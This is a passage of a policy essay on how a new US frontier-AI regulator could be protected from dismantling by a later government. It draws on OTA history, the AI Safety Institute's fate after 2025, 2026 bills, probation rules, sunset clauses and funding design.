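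The Federation of American Scientists says that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took most of a decade to earn both parties' trust. Its board stopped choosing staff and advisory panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of partisan fights. In 1984 OTA refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a critical paper on missile defence. By 1988 an Associated Press headline described it as a "nonpartisan player".

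That refusal helped OTA's reputation for independence, but the same work on missile defence was one of the grievances Republicans still held in 1995.

An agency with money and hiring authority can fill its offices within months. Support from outside groups takes longer to develop, because they have to use the agency's work several times before they rely on it, and they may not learn whether its judgements were good until years later. If that support takes eight or ten years to develop, most new agencies will face a president from the other party before they have it.

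Age alone does not protect an agency, since OTA was closed after 23 years. A founding coalition can protect an agency better by organising supporters before it gets its powers, so that support is in place when hiring starts.

### Whether preventing harm can win supporters

A regulator that prevents harm finds it especially hard to win supporters. Suppose a safety rule costs ten companies $10 million a year each and saves 100 lives a year in a country of 300 million people. Each company knows what it pays, but none of the 100 people knows that the rule saved them, so they cannot organise to defend it. If the regulator is very successful, the public may conclude that the danger was exaggerated.

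The benefit of an agency's work is easier to see after a disaster. When the National Transportation Safety Board asked to keep its probationary staff in February 2025, its chair could point to fatal crashes those employees were investigating. But a regulator whose purpose is to prevent disasters can hardly rely on them to keep its staff.

Harvey Wiley built public support for the Agriculture Department's Chemistry Bureau, which later became the Food and Drug Administration. As its head, he campaigned for about 20 years for a national law against unsafe and mislabelled food and medicine. He lectured around the country and sent Congress data from his studies. In the best known of these, which began in 1902, young volunteers ate meals containing common preservatives while his staff recorded how ill they became. Carpenter reports that by 1905 Wiley was a household name.

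More than 100 organisations backed his bill, and their members had their own reasons, which did not depend on knowing whose lives it would save. State officials and chemists needed common standards. The Women's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in many patent medicines. Some manufacturers, including Heinz, wanted to stop competitors from underselling them with adulterated food. The outcry over *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about the meatpacking industry, helped the bill pass Congress in 1906. Carpenter writes that the coalition then defended the bureau "at every turn" against attempts to restrict its work.

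Outside support was less effective against the president. In 1908 Theodore Roosevelt appointed a panel of outside scientists to review Wiley's findings, and the panel overruled Wiley on the preservative sodium benzoate. Wiley resigned in 1912, but the bureau and the law remained in place.

Unlike some safety regulators, Wiley also had the advantage of not having to persuade anyone that the danger was real, because bad food and fraudulent medicines were already making people ill. A regulator meant to prevent a disaster that has never happened has no victims to speak for it, and would have to rely more on groups that use its work for other purposes, as the chemists and manufacturers used Wiley's.

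## Whether an AI regulator should be protected from a later government

A government that wants to regulate advanced AI may have to hire most of the regulator's staff in a hurry. Suppose that companies or governments agree to halt or slow the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. The pause gives the government time to recruit people who can test these models, check that companies are keeping to the agreement and advise on when development can safely continue. Each month of delay costs the companies money and postpones any benefits from the next models, so the government is under pressure to hire quickly. An election could then bring in leaders who never wanted the pause.

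The closest steps to such a pause so far have been voluntary. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused training of its most capable models in September 2026. The same month, President Trump asked leading AI companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing" under a safety pact, but his administration has not explained how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

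### The proposals of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wants a law to slow development, based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and pacing frontier development as a whole.

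In the summary of this plan by Parekh (2026), in *AI*, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block public releases and training runs inside companies. A qualified agency would also hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities. Parekh thinks this comes close to "a license to train".

The five principles cover an agency's powers over companies but don't address how a later government could treat the agency. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would limit a government that wanted to misuse the regulator, but it would not keep the regulator staffed. His preference for letting states go further than federal law is more relevant to whether regulation would last, because state rules would still apply if the federal regulator stopped working.

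Anthropic had earlier circulated a more cautious draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said it had shared the text with a few congressional offices and was still working out whether its newer ideas about pacing could become policy (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

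According to Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026), the draft bill would make the Commerce Department the regulator and require outside evaluators to grade the most powerful models every 180 days. One federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The government would have to show an imminent risk that the model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026).

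Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that, under Anthropic's draft bill, the court would owe no deference to the department, and the department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. The draft would also override many state laws on frontier AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to revise it.

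The draft leaves the regulator's appropriation blank, so it does not determine how many people the department could hire. The draft's rigidity would have mixed effects after a change of government. A hostile commerce secretary could not weaken the standards, because the department would have no power to set them, and companies would still have to pay for their evaluations. But the secretary could choose never to ask the court to suspend a model.

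The main rival is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, with three sponsors from each party. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes an under secretary of commerce for AI security who would write rules for developers' safety plans, assess incident reports and license the independent organisations that audit the largest companies. Only Congress could then abolish the post, but the president would choose who held it, and that person could change the rules. Officials could also adjust how much computing power brings a model under the law, so a later under secretary might raise the threshold until few models were covered.

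Another of Obernolte's bills deals more directly with permanence, because it would write the government's existing AI testing centre into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

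Each of Obernolte's bills will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes first. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass.

### The argument for protection

The case for shielding a new AI regulator has four steps:

1. The regulator will be young when power first changes hands.
2. Its opponents may then be in government.
3. Losing it would be costly and slow to repair.
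4. A later government should therefore find it hard to undo.

The timing of American elections makes the claim about the regulator's youth plausible. If Trump signed the law creating it in July 2027, the regulator would be about 18 months old when the next president took office in January 2029. If it hired at a steady rate and no one left, about two-thirds of its recruits would be in their first year. With two-year trial periods, nearly all the recruits would be easy to dismiss.

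This depends on the starting date, though. A regulator created just after an inauguration would have almost four years to prepare. One built around the existing testing centre would also start with some experienced staff, but the centre is too small to supply much of a large agency's workforce.

It is harder to predict whether opponents would take over. The presidency changed party at 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, so another change is at least as likely as not. But the new party might not oppose the regulator. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds jointly urged the White House to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

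Senators who want the government to know what an AI model can do may still object when a regulator prevents a company in their state from training one. A regulator that enforced a pause would make enemies in both parties, including the one that created it.

### The AI Safety Institute after 2025

The closest test so far is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration launched in 2023 to evaluate advanced AI systems and set standards. It was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The institute grew out of an executive order on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips*. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, but the repeal did not close the institute (Fortune, 2025).

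On February 19, 2025, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people and that this would gut its AI Safety Institute, which had lost its leader earlier that month. The dismissals would affect about 15 percent of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. GZERO Media noted that because the institute was new, it could be especially vulnerable to cuts in probationary staff. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Reported Mass Layoffs at NIST's AI Safety Institute* (2025) called the reported plans "an alarming threat" to the country's ability to develop AI responsibly.

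The actual cut was far smaller. On March 3 NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 2 percent of its staff. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS Act offices, which were subsidising American chip factories and research, and none were technical staff (Axios, 2025). One dismissed employee estimated that two-thirds of the CHIPS staff had lost their jobs (Nextgov, *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees*, 2025).

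A court order may explain part of the difference, since Judge Alsup had ruled against OPM's directive a few days earlier. But his order did not cover NIST, which went ahead with some dismissals anyway. A more likely reason is that the administration had a use for the people it kept. NIST spared some CHIPS employees because they were still paying out money to companies, and the Justice Department had kept its probationary lawyers for a similar reason. Closing the institute would also have saved very little money.

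The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, dropping "safety" from the name. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its work changed less. It still evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities, and it has a role in the administration's plans for testing them before release, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

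This looks like the adaptation that Greasley and Hanretty suggested for British agencies, in which a body survives by becoming useful to a new government. It is evidence that a government of the other party may keep an AI testing body it inherits. But the institute could not give companies orders, and they gave it access voluntarily. The administration therefore had much less reason to attack it than it would have had to attack a regulator that was stopping companies from training models.

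### The cost of losing a regulator

Although the centre kept its technical staff in March 2025, it was in poor shape by late 2026. In April the administration dismissed a new director within days of hiring him. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of NIST then also served as acting director. The centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its $10 million budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News.

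In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The following month, ABC News said that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress test results. Supporters think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a president has more reason to fund tests if he controls the results.

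Some of this damage would be easy to repair: a new director could resume publication within weeks if staff had kept the unpublished results. Replacing people who left would take longer. Under Biden's AI hiring programme, the whole federal government had recruited 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, according to Lawfare. A regulator that needed several hundred specialists would be trying to match that total by itself while competing with companies that pay far more.

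Lost time also matters more in AI than in most fields. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly write usable code four years earlier and now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. If rebuilding a regulator took two years, its new staff would face models very different from those their predecessors had tested.

The harm also depends on what the law requires when the regulator stops working. Under Anthropic's draft, companies can proceed unless the government persuades a court to suspend a model, so they would be almost unrestrained if the regulator had no staff. If companies needed approval before training a model, losing the staff would halt development. Companies would then press the government either to rebuild the regulator or to repeal the approval rule, and repeal would be quicker.

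If the United States lost its AI regulator, some expertise would remain among British officials, private evaluators and the AI companies, all of whom can test models. None of them could enforce an American law, but a new regulator could hire some of these people and reuse their methods. Replacing the regulator would probably still be expensive and slow, though the institute's history suggests that a government may weaken such a body without destroying it.

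### The case against protection

Even if all of this is right, any agency's founders could make much the same argument. Those who want to make the regulator hard for a later government to undo also have to show that the later government is likely to be making a mistake, or that its mistakes would be much worse than its predecessor's.

Elections are supposed to change policy. If a candidate promises to end a pause and wins, the voters have a strong claim to get what they chose. A pause would affect jobs, medical research, national security and very large companies, so few decisions belong more clearly to elected politicians. Protecting the regulator would let people who lost the election keep some control over the decision. It would also make it harder for voters to know whom to blame, which was one of Chief Justice Roberts's reasons for letting presidents dismiss commissioners.

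The founders may also have got the regulator wrong. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone has defined self-improving AI clearly enough to ban it. For example, it is unclear whether the term would cover a company using a coding agent to improve its training software, or letting the agent run experiments and pick the best results. Lorica would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI within each industry.

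The bills show how much is still uncertain. Anthropic's draft covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, while the FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26, ten times higher. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the testing centre's funding to $100 million a year, acknowledging that nobody could yet know how much it needed. He also withdrew one to remove a cap on its technical experts, because the right number was unclear too. If the sponsor does not know how large the centre should be, he has little basis for making its design permanent.

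A regulator built in haste would also be easy to capture. Many of the people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them, and those the regulator hired might go back. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim reports that the lawyer Charlie Bullock predicts they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". A pause can also help the leading company by stopping its rivals from catching up. Once an industry has captured a regulator, legal protection makes it harder for a later government to reform it.

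The most serious danger is that the regulator continues a pause after the reasons for it have gone. Officials who approve a dangerous model will be blamed for the harm it does, but hardly anyone will notice if their caution delays a treatment by two years. Staff hired to oversee a pause may also lose their jobs when it ends. Researchers might solve the safety problem that justified the pause, or a rival country might break the agreement. In either case a new government would have good reason to act at once, and if it could not overrule the regulator, the delay might lead to deaths or leave the country weaker than its rivals.

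### Slowing a reversal without preventing it

The objection about elections is strongest against a regulator that no later government could remove. Congress cannot create such a regulator by ordinary legislation, because a later Congress can always repeal the law. It can try to ensure that ending the regulator requires a vote, a public explanation and some time. Without such protection, a president's appointees could remove most of a young regulator's staff in a week without a vote, as they tried to do at the CFPB.

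Requiring a vote can serve democracy as much as obstruct it. Voters elect both Congress and the president, and there is a good argument that neither should be able to cancel a law on its own if both approved it. A public process also gives voters and the regulator's supporters a chance to hear the reasons and respond. At the CFPB, by contrast, the plan came to light through a leak and a lawsuit.

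This reply has limits. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can preserve a regulator that the president and a majority in both chambers want to abolish. A regulator created during a scare could outlast public support for it by many years. Being told that abolition is slow rather than impossible will not reassure a government with only four years in office.

How much protection is worth having depends partly on the costs of delay. Let p be the chance that the later government is right to remove the regulator, and D the cost of delaying a justified removal. Let L be the cost of a mistaken removal, and q the chance that delay would prevent one. Protection is worthwhile if

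(1 − p)·q·L > p·D

Suppose the later government is as likely to be right as wrong, and delay would prevent a quarter of mistaken removals. Protection is then worthwhile only if the harm from a mistaken removal (L) is more than four times the harm from delaying a justified one (D). If the later government would instead be right only one time in five, protection is worthwhile whenever L is greater than D.

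People who disagree about AI risk will disagree about all these numbers. D could be enormous if the law protects both the regulator and the pause, but lawmakers can make it much smaller by separating the two. If the law lets a new government lift the pause promptly but makes it slower to dismiss the people who test models, a justified reversal costs little more than some extra salaries. Even at the $100 million a year that Obernolte considered for the testing centre, keeping the staff a year too long would cost little compared with delaying useful AI by a year.

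A government that wants faster AI development may still need to know what the models can do. The Trump administration took a hands-off approach to AI companies but kept the testing centre, which suggests that governments with very different policies can use the same expertise. That makes the staff easier to defend than any policy they enforce.

The separation would never be complete, because testers choose which dangers to look for and how to describe the results. A new government might also reasonably suspect staff who had spent two years enforcing a pause it opposed. It should be able to appoint new leaders and change priorities. There is a much stronger argument for preventing it from removing most of the regulator's staff than for preventing it from redirecting their work.

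Congress can protect staff without freezing the rules. A regulator of a fast-moving technology will have to correct its early mistakes, and Anthropic's draft would make that difficult, because stronger standards would require new legislation. Nat Purser of AVERI argues that a law overriding state rules should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time", as Hashim reports. The same flexibility would let a hostile leader weaken the rules, so Congress has to decide whether it worries more about that or about early mistakes that are hard to correct.

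### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to assess the law by a certain date, but leaves it in force if the legislature does nothing. Deadlock therefore helps the regulator's opponents under a sunset clause, since they only have to block renewal, but hinders them under a review clause, since they have to pass a repeal.

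The American argument over sunsets dates to 1789, when Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that one generation had no right to bind the next, and that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would make people uncertain of their rights, and that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones build. Both points apply to an AI regulator. Voters in 2035 should not be bound by a guess that Congress made in 2027, but specialists may not leave secure jobs for an agency that could close in two years.

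A short sunset clause would be particularly risky for a young regulator. If Congress passed the law in July 2027 with a two-year limit, renewal would fall due six months after the next presidential inauguration, when the regulator would still have few allies and many recent hires. A new president could end it by vetoing the renewal, as Andrew Jackson did with the Second Bank. The companies it regulated could also demand weaker rules in return for supporting renewal.

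A regulator that needs repeated renewal faces a large risk over time, even if each renewal is fairly likely. If it had to win renewal every four years and had an 80 percent chance each time, it would have about a 51 percent chance of passing all three renewals in 12 years. At the average hazard in Lewis's data, 3.8 percent a year, about 63 percent of agencies would last that long. To match that, the regulator would need about an 86 percent chance of renewal each time, even if nobody tried to abolish it in between.

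A sunset makes much more sense for the pause. Emergency powers tend to outlive their justification, and an expiry date forces their supporters to make the case again with newer evidence. Anthropic's draft applies a similar idea to individual models by limiting the court's first suspension to 45 days. But a pause could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel in Congress while the models were still unsafe. Lawmakers could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a vote before the expiry date.

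A pause could also end when companies meet a condition instead of on a set date. Amodei's plan would hold back models until their safeguards matched their capabilities, and OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on capability that would rise as companies prove their safeguards, according to Parekh. This ties the length of the pause to the danger. But someone has to judge whether the condition has been met, and if that is the regulator, its staff decide how long their own powers last. An outside review would be a useful check.

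For the regulator itself, a review clause is the better choice. A review after four or five years would give it time to produce results and would probably come after at least one presidential election. Obernolte's bill for the testing centre is close to this model. The bill's authorisation of funds ends in 2032, which would prompt Congress to review the centre. However, Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation expires.

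## Measures that could protect an AI regulator

A regulator can lose its recruits, its permanent staff, its money, its legal existence or its work, and a measure that prevents one of these losses usually does little to prevent the others. Most published proposals on AI oversight concern what a regulator should do, but two discuss how it could survive. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* proposes spreading expertise and enforcement beyond the executive branch, because "one's allies will not be in power forever". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger version of the government's AI testing centre, with several years of funding and scheduled reviews. Measures below without a named proposer are inferred from what happened to other agencies in 2025 and 2026.

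### Hiring early

Probationary employees are the easiest to dismiss, so the timing of a regulator's hiring affects how many people it could lose. Suppose it hires 100 people in its first year, 300 in its second and 200 in its third, and nobody leaves. At month 24, 300 of its 400 staff are in their first year, and at month 36, 200 of its 600 are. If probation lasts two years, the 300 people hired in the second year are also still exposed at that point.

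The picture improves if the regulator hires the same 600 people in the order 300, 200, 100.

| Hires in years 1, 2 and 3 | Exposed at month 24 (one-year probation) | Exposed at month 36 (one-year probation) | Exposed at month 36 (two-year probation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 300, 200 | 75% | 33% | 83% |
| 300, 200, 100 | 40% | 17% | 50% |

Hiring early helps less if the government changes soon after the regulator opens. Assuming one-year probation and steady hiring within each year, if the next inauguration came 18 months after opening, 80 percent of staff would still be on probation under the first schedule and 63 percent under the second.

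Early hiring also costs more. The second schedule uses about 300 extra years of staff time over the three years, or $60 million if each employee costs $200,000 a year. The regulator gets more work done in return, but it has to choose half its staff before it knows what it needs. The plan's main weakness is recruitment, since 300 AI specialists in one year is more than Biden's hiring programme found for the whole government. If only 100 good candidates apply, the regulator should hire 100 and accept the greater exposure.

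### Recruits who already have full rights

A regulator can also recruit from other parts of the government, because these hires may already have full rights against dismissal. *Navigating Probationary & Trial Periods* (Jackson and Ward, 2024), a set of training slides for Navy personnel staff, explains that those rights can apply even during probation. In one example, an employee who had worked for another agency since 2011 moved to the Air Force in 2019 and was dismissed during a new probationary period. The employee was entitled to notice and a full appeal, because in the competitive service the statute counts continuous service in any agency and any line of work. A gap of even one working day can break that continuity.

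If 60 of the 200 people hired in the third year of the first schedule had such rights, the exposed share at month 36 would fall from 33 to 23 percent.

Trump's 2025 order on probation makes the protection from earlier service less secure. It created Civil Service Rule XI (reproduced in CustomsMobile, 2025), which counts earlier service towards probation only if it was in the same agency and the same line of work. So a specialist who moves to the regulator could be on probation under the rule while having full rights under the statute. The statute should prevail, but the specialist might have to establish that in an appeal after losing the job.

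The main drawback of recruiting experts from other agencies is that those agencies have few to spare. The biggest threat to these recruits is that a president could move their jobs into Schedule Policy/Career, where they would lose their rights under OPM's rule. Congress could forbid the president to move the regulator's technical jobs into that schedule. Keeping model testing and rule-writing in separate jobs would also make it harder to argue that testers influence policy.

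### Probation set by statute

Congress can set the terms of probation for a single agency. According to Jackson and Ward, it set a two-year probationary period for the Defense Department in 2015 and repealed it from the end of 2022. The general statute on probation contains few standards, according to Gilbert Employment Law's *New Executive Order Significantly Modifies Probationary Period Rules for Federal Employees* (2025). But Rule XI does not apply where a statute provides otherwise, so Congress could set a six-month period for an AI regulator.

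Most recruits in the excepted service must wait two years for full rights. The U.S. Code (2022) sets that wait separately from the trial period, so shortening the trial period would not be enough unless Congress also changed the wait.

The length of probation matters for the Federation of American Scientists' plan, which would use special hiring powers, including direct hire and the excepted service, to recruit 80 to 150 technical staff. Direct hire lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants for competitive-service jobs, where probation lasts one year. An excepted-service appointment may be just as quick but can leave a recruit on probation for two years. On the first hiring schedule, 33 percent of staff would still be on probation at month 36 if it lasted one year, compared with 83 percent if it lasted two.

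Congress could instead keep the one-year period and change how it ends. Under Rule XI, recruits lose their jobs unless someone certifies them. OPM's *Updated Guidance on President Trump's Executive Order Strengthening Probationary Periods* (Hinton, 2025) says a political appointee or senior executive should ideally make that decision. A statute could keep recruits by default and allow a dismissal only when a supervisor documents a specific problem and a career official confirms it.

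Requiring a supervisor to document a problem with each recruit before dismissal seems better than a six-month probationary period. The regulator could still correct its hiring mistakes, which it will make if it hires quickly, but a new head would need weeks of paperwork to dismiss hundreds of people. Some poor recruits would stay. A determined head could still press supervisors to find a problem with everyone, although 200 similar findings in one month would be useful evidence in court.

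### Duties and staffing levels that a court can check

Once staff are past probation, a hostile leadership has to lay them off or take away their work. Congress can make both easier to challenge by specifying the work it wants done.

On March 14, 2025, Trump ordered seven small agencies to eliminate everything the law did not require and cut the rest to "the minimum presence and function required by law". By the end of the month, the Institute of Museum and Library Services had put all 77 of its employees on leave, and the Minority Business Development Agency 46 of its 49. Twenty-one states sued over these two agencies and two others.

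John McConnell, a federal judge in Rhode Island, ruled for the states. The government had cited *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let the Indian Health Service end a programme for children. In *Memorandum and Order*, McConnell (2025) found that case different because Congress had never created the children's programme by statute, had funded it only through a lump sum, and had not mentioned its staffing. For the four agencies in the states' case, Congress had passed founding statutes, appropriated specific amounts and given directions about staff and operations.

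An AI regulator's founders could use those three points as a drafting guide. The third helped most with the Interagency Council on Homelessness, which by law must have an executive director and at least five regional coordinators. The council said in its own plan that it needed at least 13 people, but its staff fell to two after a DOGE directive. Expert evidence wasn't needed to show that this was below the legal minimum of six.

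In its spending law for 2026, Congress set a vaguer requirement that the Education Department and HHS keep enough staff to carry out their statutory duties in a timely manner (Government Executive, 2026). This requirement adapts better to changing needs, but the department makes the first estimate of how many staff it needs, and anyone who disagrees has to prove it wrong.

If the law sets a fixed minimum number of staff, a hostile president knows exactly how far he can cut, and under the March 2025 order that number would have become a target. If the minimum is 150 testers and the regulator has 600 staff, the rule doesn't protect the other 450. A floor of 80 percent of average staffing over the previous two years would rise as the agency grew. But it would also fall if staff left gradually, and after a pause it would keep people the regulator no longer needed.

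Legal deadlines make it easier to see when a regulator is neglecting its work. The law could require the regulator to test each covered model within 60 days and give Congress the results within 90. However, staff may rush to meet the deadlines, or neglect a new danger in order to finish routine tests. A court could order the regulator to produce a late assessment, but could do little to ensure its quality.

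A deadline is stronger if something happens automatically when the regulator misses it. Asterisk praises such a provision in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill to protect AI company staff who report dangers. If the Labor Department has not decided a retaliation complaint within 180 days, the employee can take it to a federal court. Similarly, if the regulator missed a deadline for testing, a licensed outside evaluator could do the test at the company's expense. Asterisk concedes that a hostile department could issue a hurried, badly reasoned decision just before the deadline. A hostile AI regulator could do the same.

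Even a regulator that tests every model can lose its influence. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the testing centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that the results had little effect on the decision. Congress could require the Commerce Secretary to get the regulator's written assessment before restricting or clearing a model, and to explain any disagreement. This would delay action in an emergency, so the law would need an exception, which a president could abuse.

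### Layoff bans, reports and lawsuits

Congress can also stop layoffs by refusing to fund them. The law that ended the 2025 shutdown reversed layoffs that agencies had begun during it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). A related provision barred agencies from using federal money "to initiate, carry out, implement, or otherwise notice a reduction in force" (quoted in Government Executive, 2026). The Commerce Department had sent layoff notices to 24 employees of the Minority Business Development Agency on October 10, saying their functions did not fit the secretary's priorities. It withdrew the notices after the law passed.

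That was faster than most lawsuits, but the ban was due to end on February 13, 2026. A founding statute could bar layoffs at an AI regulator for its first four years unless Congress approved them. The regulator would then have to keep whole teams that it turned out not to need, and this ban would not cover probationary dismissals or resignations.

Regular reports can reveal slower losses. The National Park Service lost nearly a quarter of its permanent staff in a year, and Congress then asked for staffing briefings every 60 days, according to Washington Technology's *Major takeaways for federal agencies from the latest bipartisan spending package* (2026). Reports cost very little, but they help only if someone in Congress acts on them. They should also go straight to Congress, because it took about two months to ask why the testing centre had stopped publishing its assessments.

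Someone can sue only if they have lost something. The states in McConnell's case could point to grants and services, including a programme that distributes $180 million to libraries. If a regulator only restrains companies, nobody suffers a comparable loss when it is cut. The law could therefore entitle every state to the regulator's test results and technical help, so that a state would have a specific loss to point to if either stopped.

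Asterisk makes a similar proposal for a federally funded network, based at the Federal Trade Commission, that would give technical help to state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. It acknowledges that this probably needs a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress, because Republicans tend to see it as a way to bring more lawsuits. A measure granting access to the regulator's test results might be easier to pass, since it would cost less and create no new enforcement power.

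The value of such lawsuits is still uncertain. The library institute dropped out of the government's appeal in April 2026, but the appeal over the other agencies was then still awaiting a hearing, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Gutting IMLS and Other Small Agencies*. If the states lose, outsiders may find it hard to enforce even precisely written duties.

### Money that lasts beyond an election

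A victory in court does not guarantee an agency's budget. Publishers Weekly's *Trump Administration Withdraws Appeal to 2025 IMLS Decision* reports that a federal court let the administration withdraw its appeal over the Institute of Museum and Library Services days after the administration had proposed giving the institute no money for 2027.

Congress often refuses a president's requests for cuts, even when the president's party controls it. For 2026, Trump wanted to cut the Internal Revenue Service by 20 percent and the Small Business Administration by 40 percent. Congress cut the IRS by 7 percent and rejected the cut to the Small Business Administration, according to Government Executive (2026). But both agencies serve people in every district, which a new AI regulator would not do.

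The Federation of American Scientists recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own line in the budget. It estimates that an enlarged testing centre would need $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Congress is far from providing this. The existing centre has a $10 million budget, supplemented by a loan of the same size spread over two years. FedScoop reported that an early House draft would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. Transformer attributes the much lower sum in Obernolte's testing-centre bill partly to a procedural rule that limits how much an introduced bill can authorise.

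A three-year appropriation passed in 2027 would fund the regulator through the inauguration of 2029. Congress would give up some yearly control and might commit money that the regulator could not use well. The regulator's own head could still undermine this protection by spending the money slowly, and a later Congress could take back whatever remained.

Industry fees would avoid the need for a yearly funding vote. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a regulator that licenses frontier developers and is funded by their fees, as the Food and Drug Administration partly is. But if companies pay for each new AI system they submit, the regulator's income falls during a pause, when it still has to check that nobody is training in secret. A yearly charge based on a company's computing capacity would be steadier.

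The law would also have to set the fee and have the money paid to the regulator automatically. The CFPB's funding depended on a request from its director, so a hostile director could stop it. Even with automatic fees, a regulator that relies on a few large firms for its funding may become reluctant to offend them.

### A statute and a place in government

Writing the testing centre into law would help protect it from formal abolition, but a hostile administration could still remove its staff. Transformer overstates the protection when it argues that a statute would help insulate the centre and stop such an administration from easily sweeping it away. Congress wrote the Minority Business Development Agency into law in 2021, but by the spring of 2025 all its employees were on leave or working elsewhere.

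The statute did help bring them back. On May 20, 2025, two weeks after McConnell first ruled against the cuts, the government reported that it was reinstating employees and restoring grants in the states that had sued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Rhode Island v. Trump*. 18F's clients had no comparable law to enforce.

Founders also have to choose between an independent agency and an office inside a department. Independence used to protect an agency's leaders from dismissal by the president, but it has offered much less protection since the Supreme Court's 2026 ruling on removals. A separate agency still has to build its own payroll, legal and security offices during its busiest months. It is also an easier target for politicians who want credit for closing an agency.

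A department can lend a new regulator these services and some experienced staff. But its secretary can also withhold both, or put other aims first. Transformer reports that some members of Congress worry about Commerce because its main purpose is economic growth, and have discussed the Energy, State and War departments instead. The Energy Department already has national security facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. ControlAI advises against the military and the intelligence agencies, because rules about US persons would make it hard for them to deal with American companies.

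For the first few years, an office inside the Energy or Commerce Department looks safer than a separate agency, if the law assigns the testing duties to the head of the office rather than to the secretary. The secretary then couldn't simply reassign the work, though the department would lose some flexibility. The main weakness is that the president would still choose the head of the office.

### Work that others could continue

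If the regulator fails anyway, other bodies could do parts of its job.

| Body | What it could continue | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| State governments | Enforcing their own AI safety laws | Few technical staff, and Congress can override state law |
| Other federal agencies | Testing for particular dangers, such as nuclear or cyber risks | They answer to the same president |
| Allied governments | Testing models and sharing results | They cannot enforce American law |
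| Outside evaluators | Auditing companies | The companies they audit may also pay them |

Even when the arrangement works, sharing duties among several bodies means that companies face overlapping demands and the bodies may disagree. Asterisk acknowledges that dispersed authority can also slow a future government with good policies.

California, New York and Illinois have laws or pending laws on frontier AI. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for "a durable federal framework". According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would copy these state rules into federal law and then override the states. The House draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Companies can reasonably argue for one set of rules instead of fifty, but if Congress overrides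 the states and a later president disables the federal regulator, no one would be left to enforce the rules.

Congress could make the override of state laws conditional, so that they would apply again if the regulator missed its testing deadlines for six months or fell below its minimum staff. Companies that prefer a single federal rule would then have a reason to want the regulator staffed. A hostile administration would deny that the condition had been met, so the law should leave that finding to GAO or a court.

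Among the allies, Britain's AI Security Institute is the best placed to help. It has more than three times the American centre's staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents on recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. However, the companies give the British institute access voluntarily and could stop.

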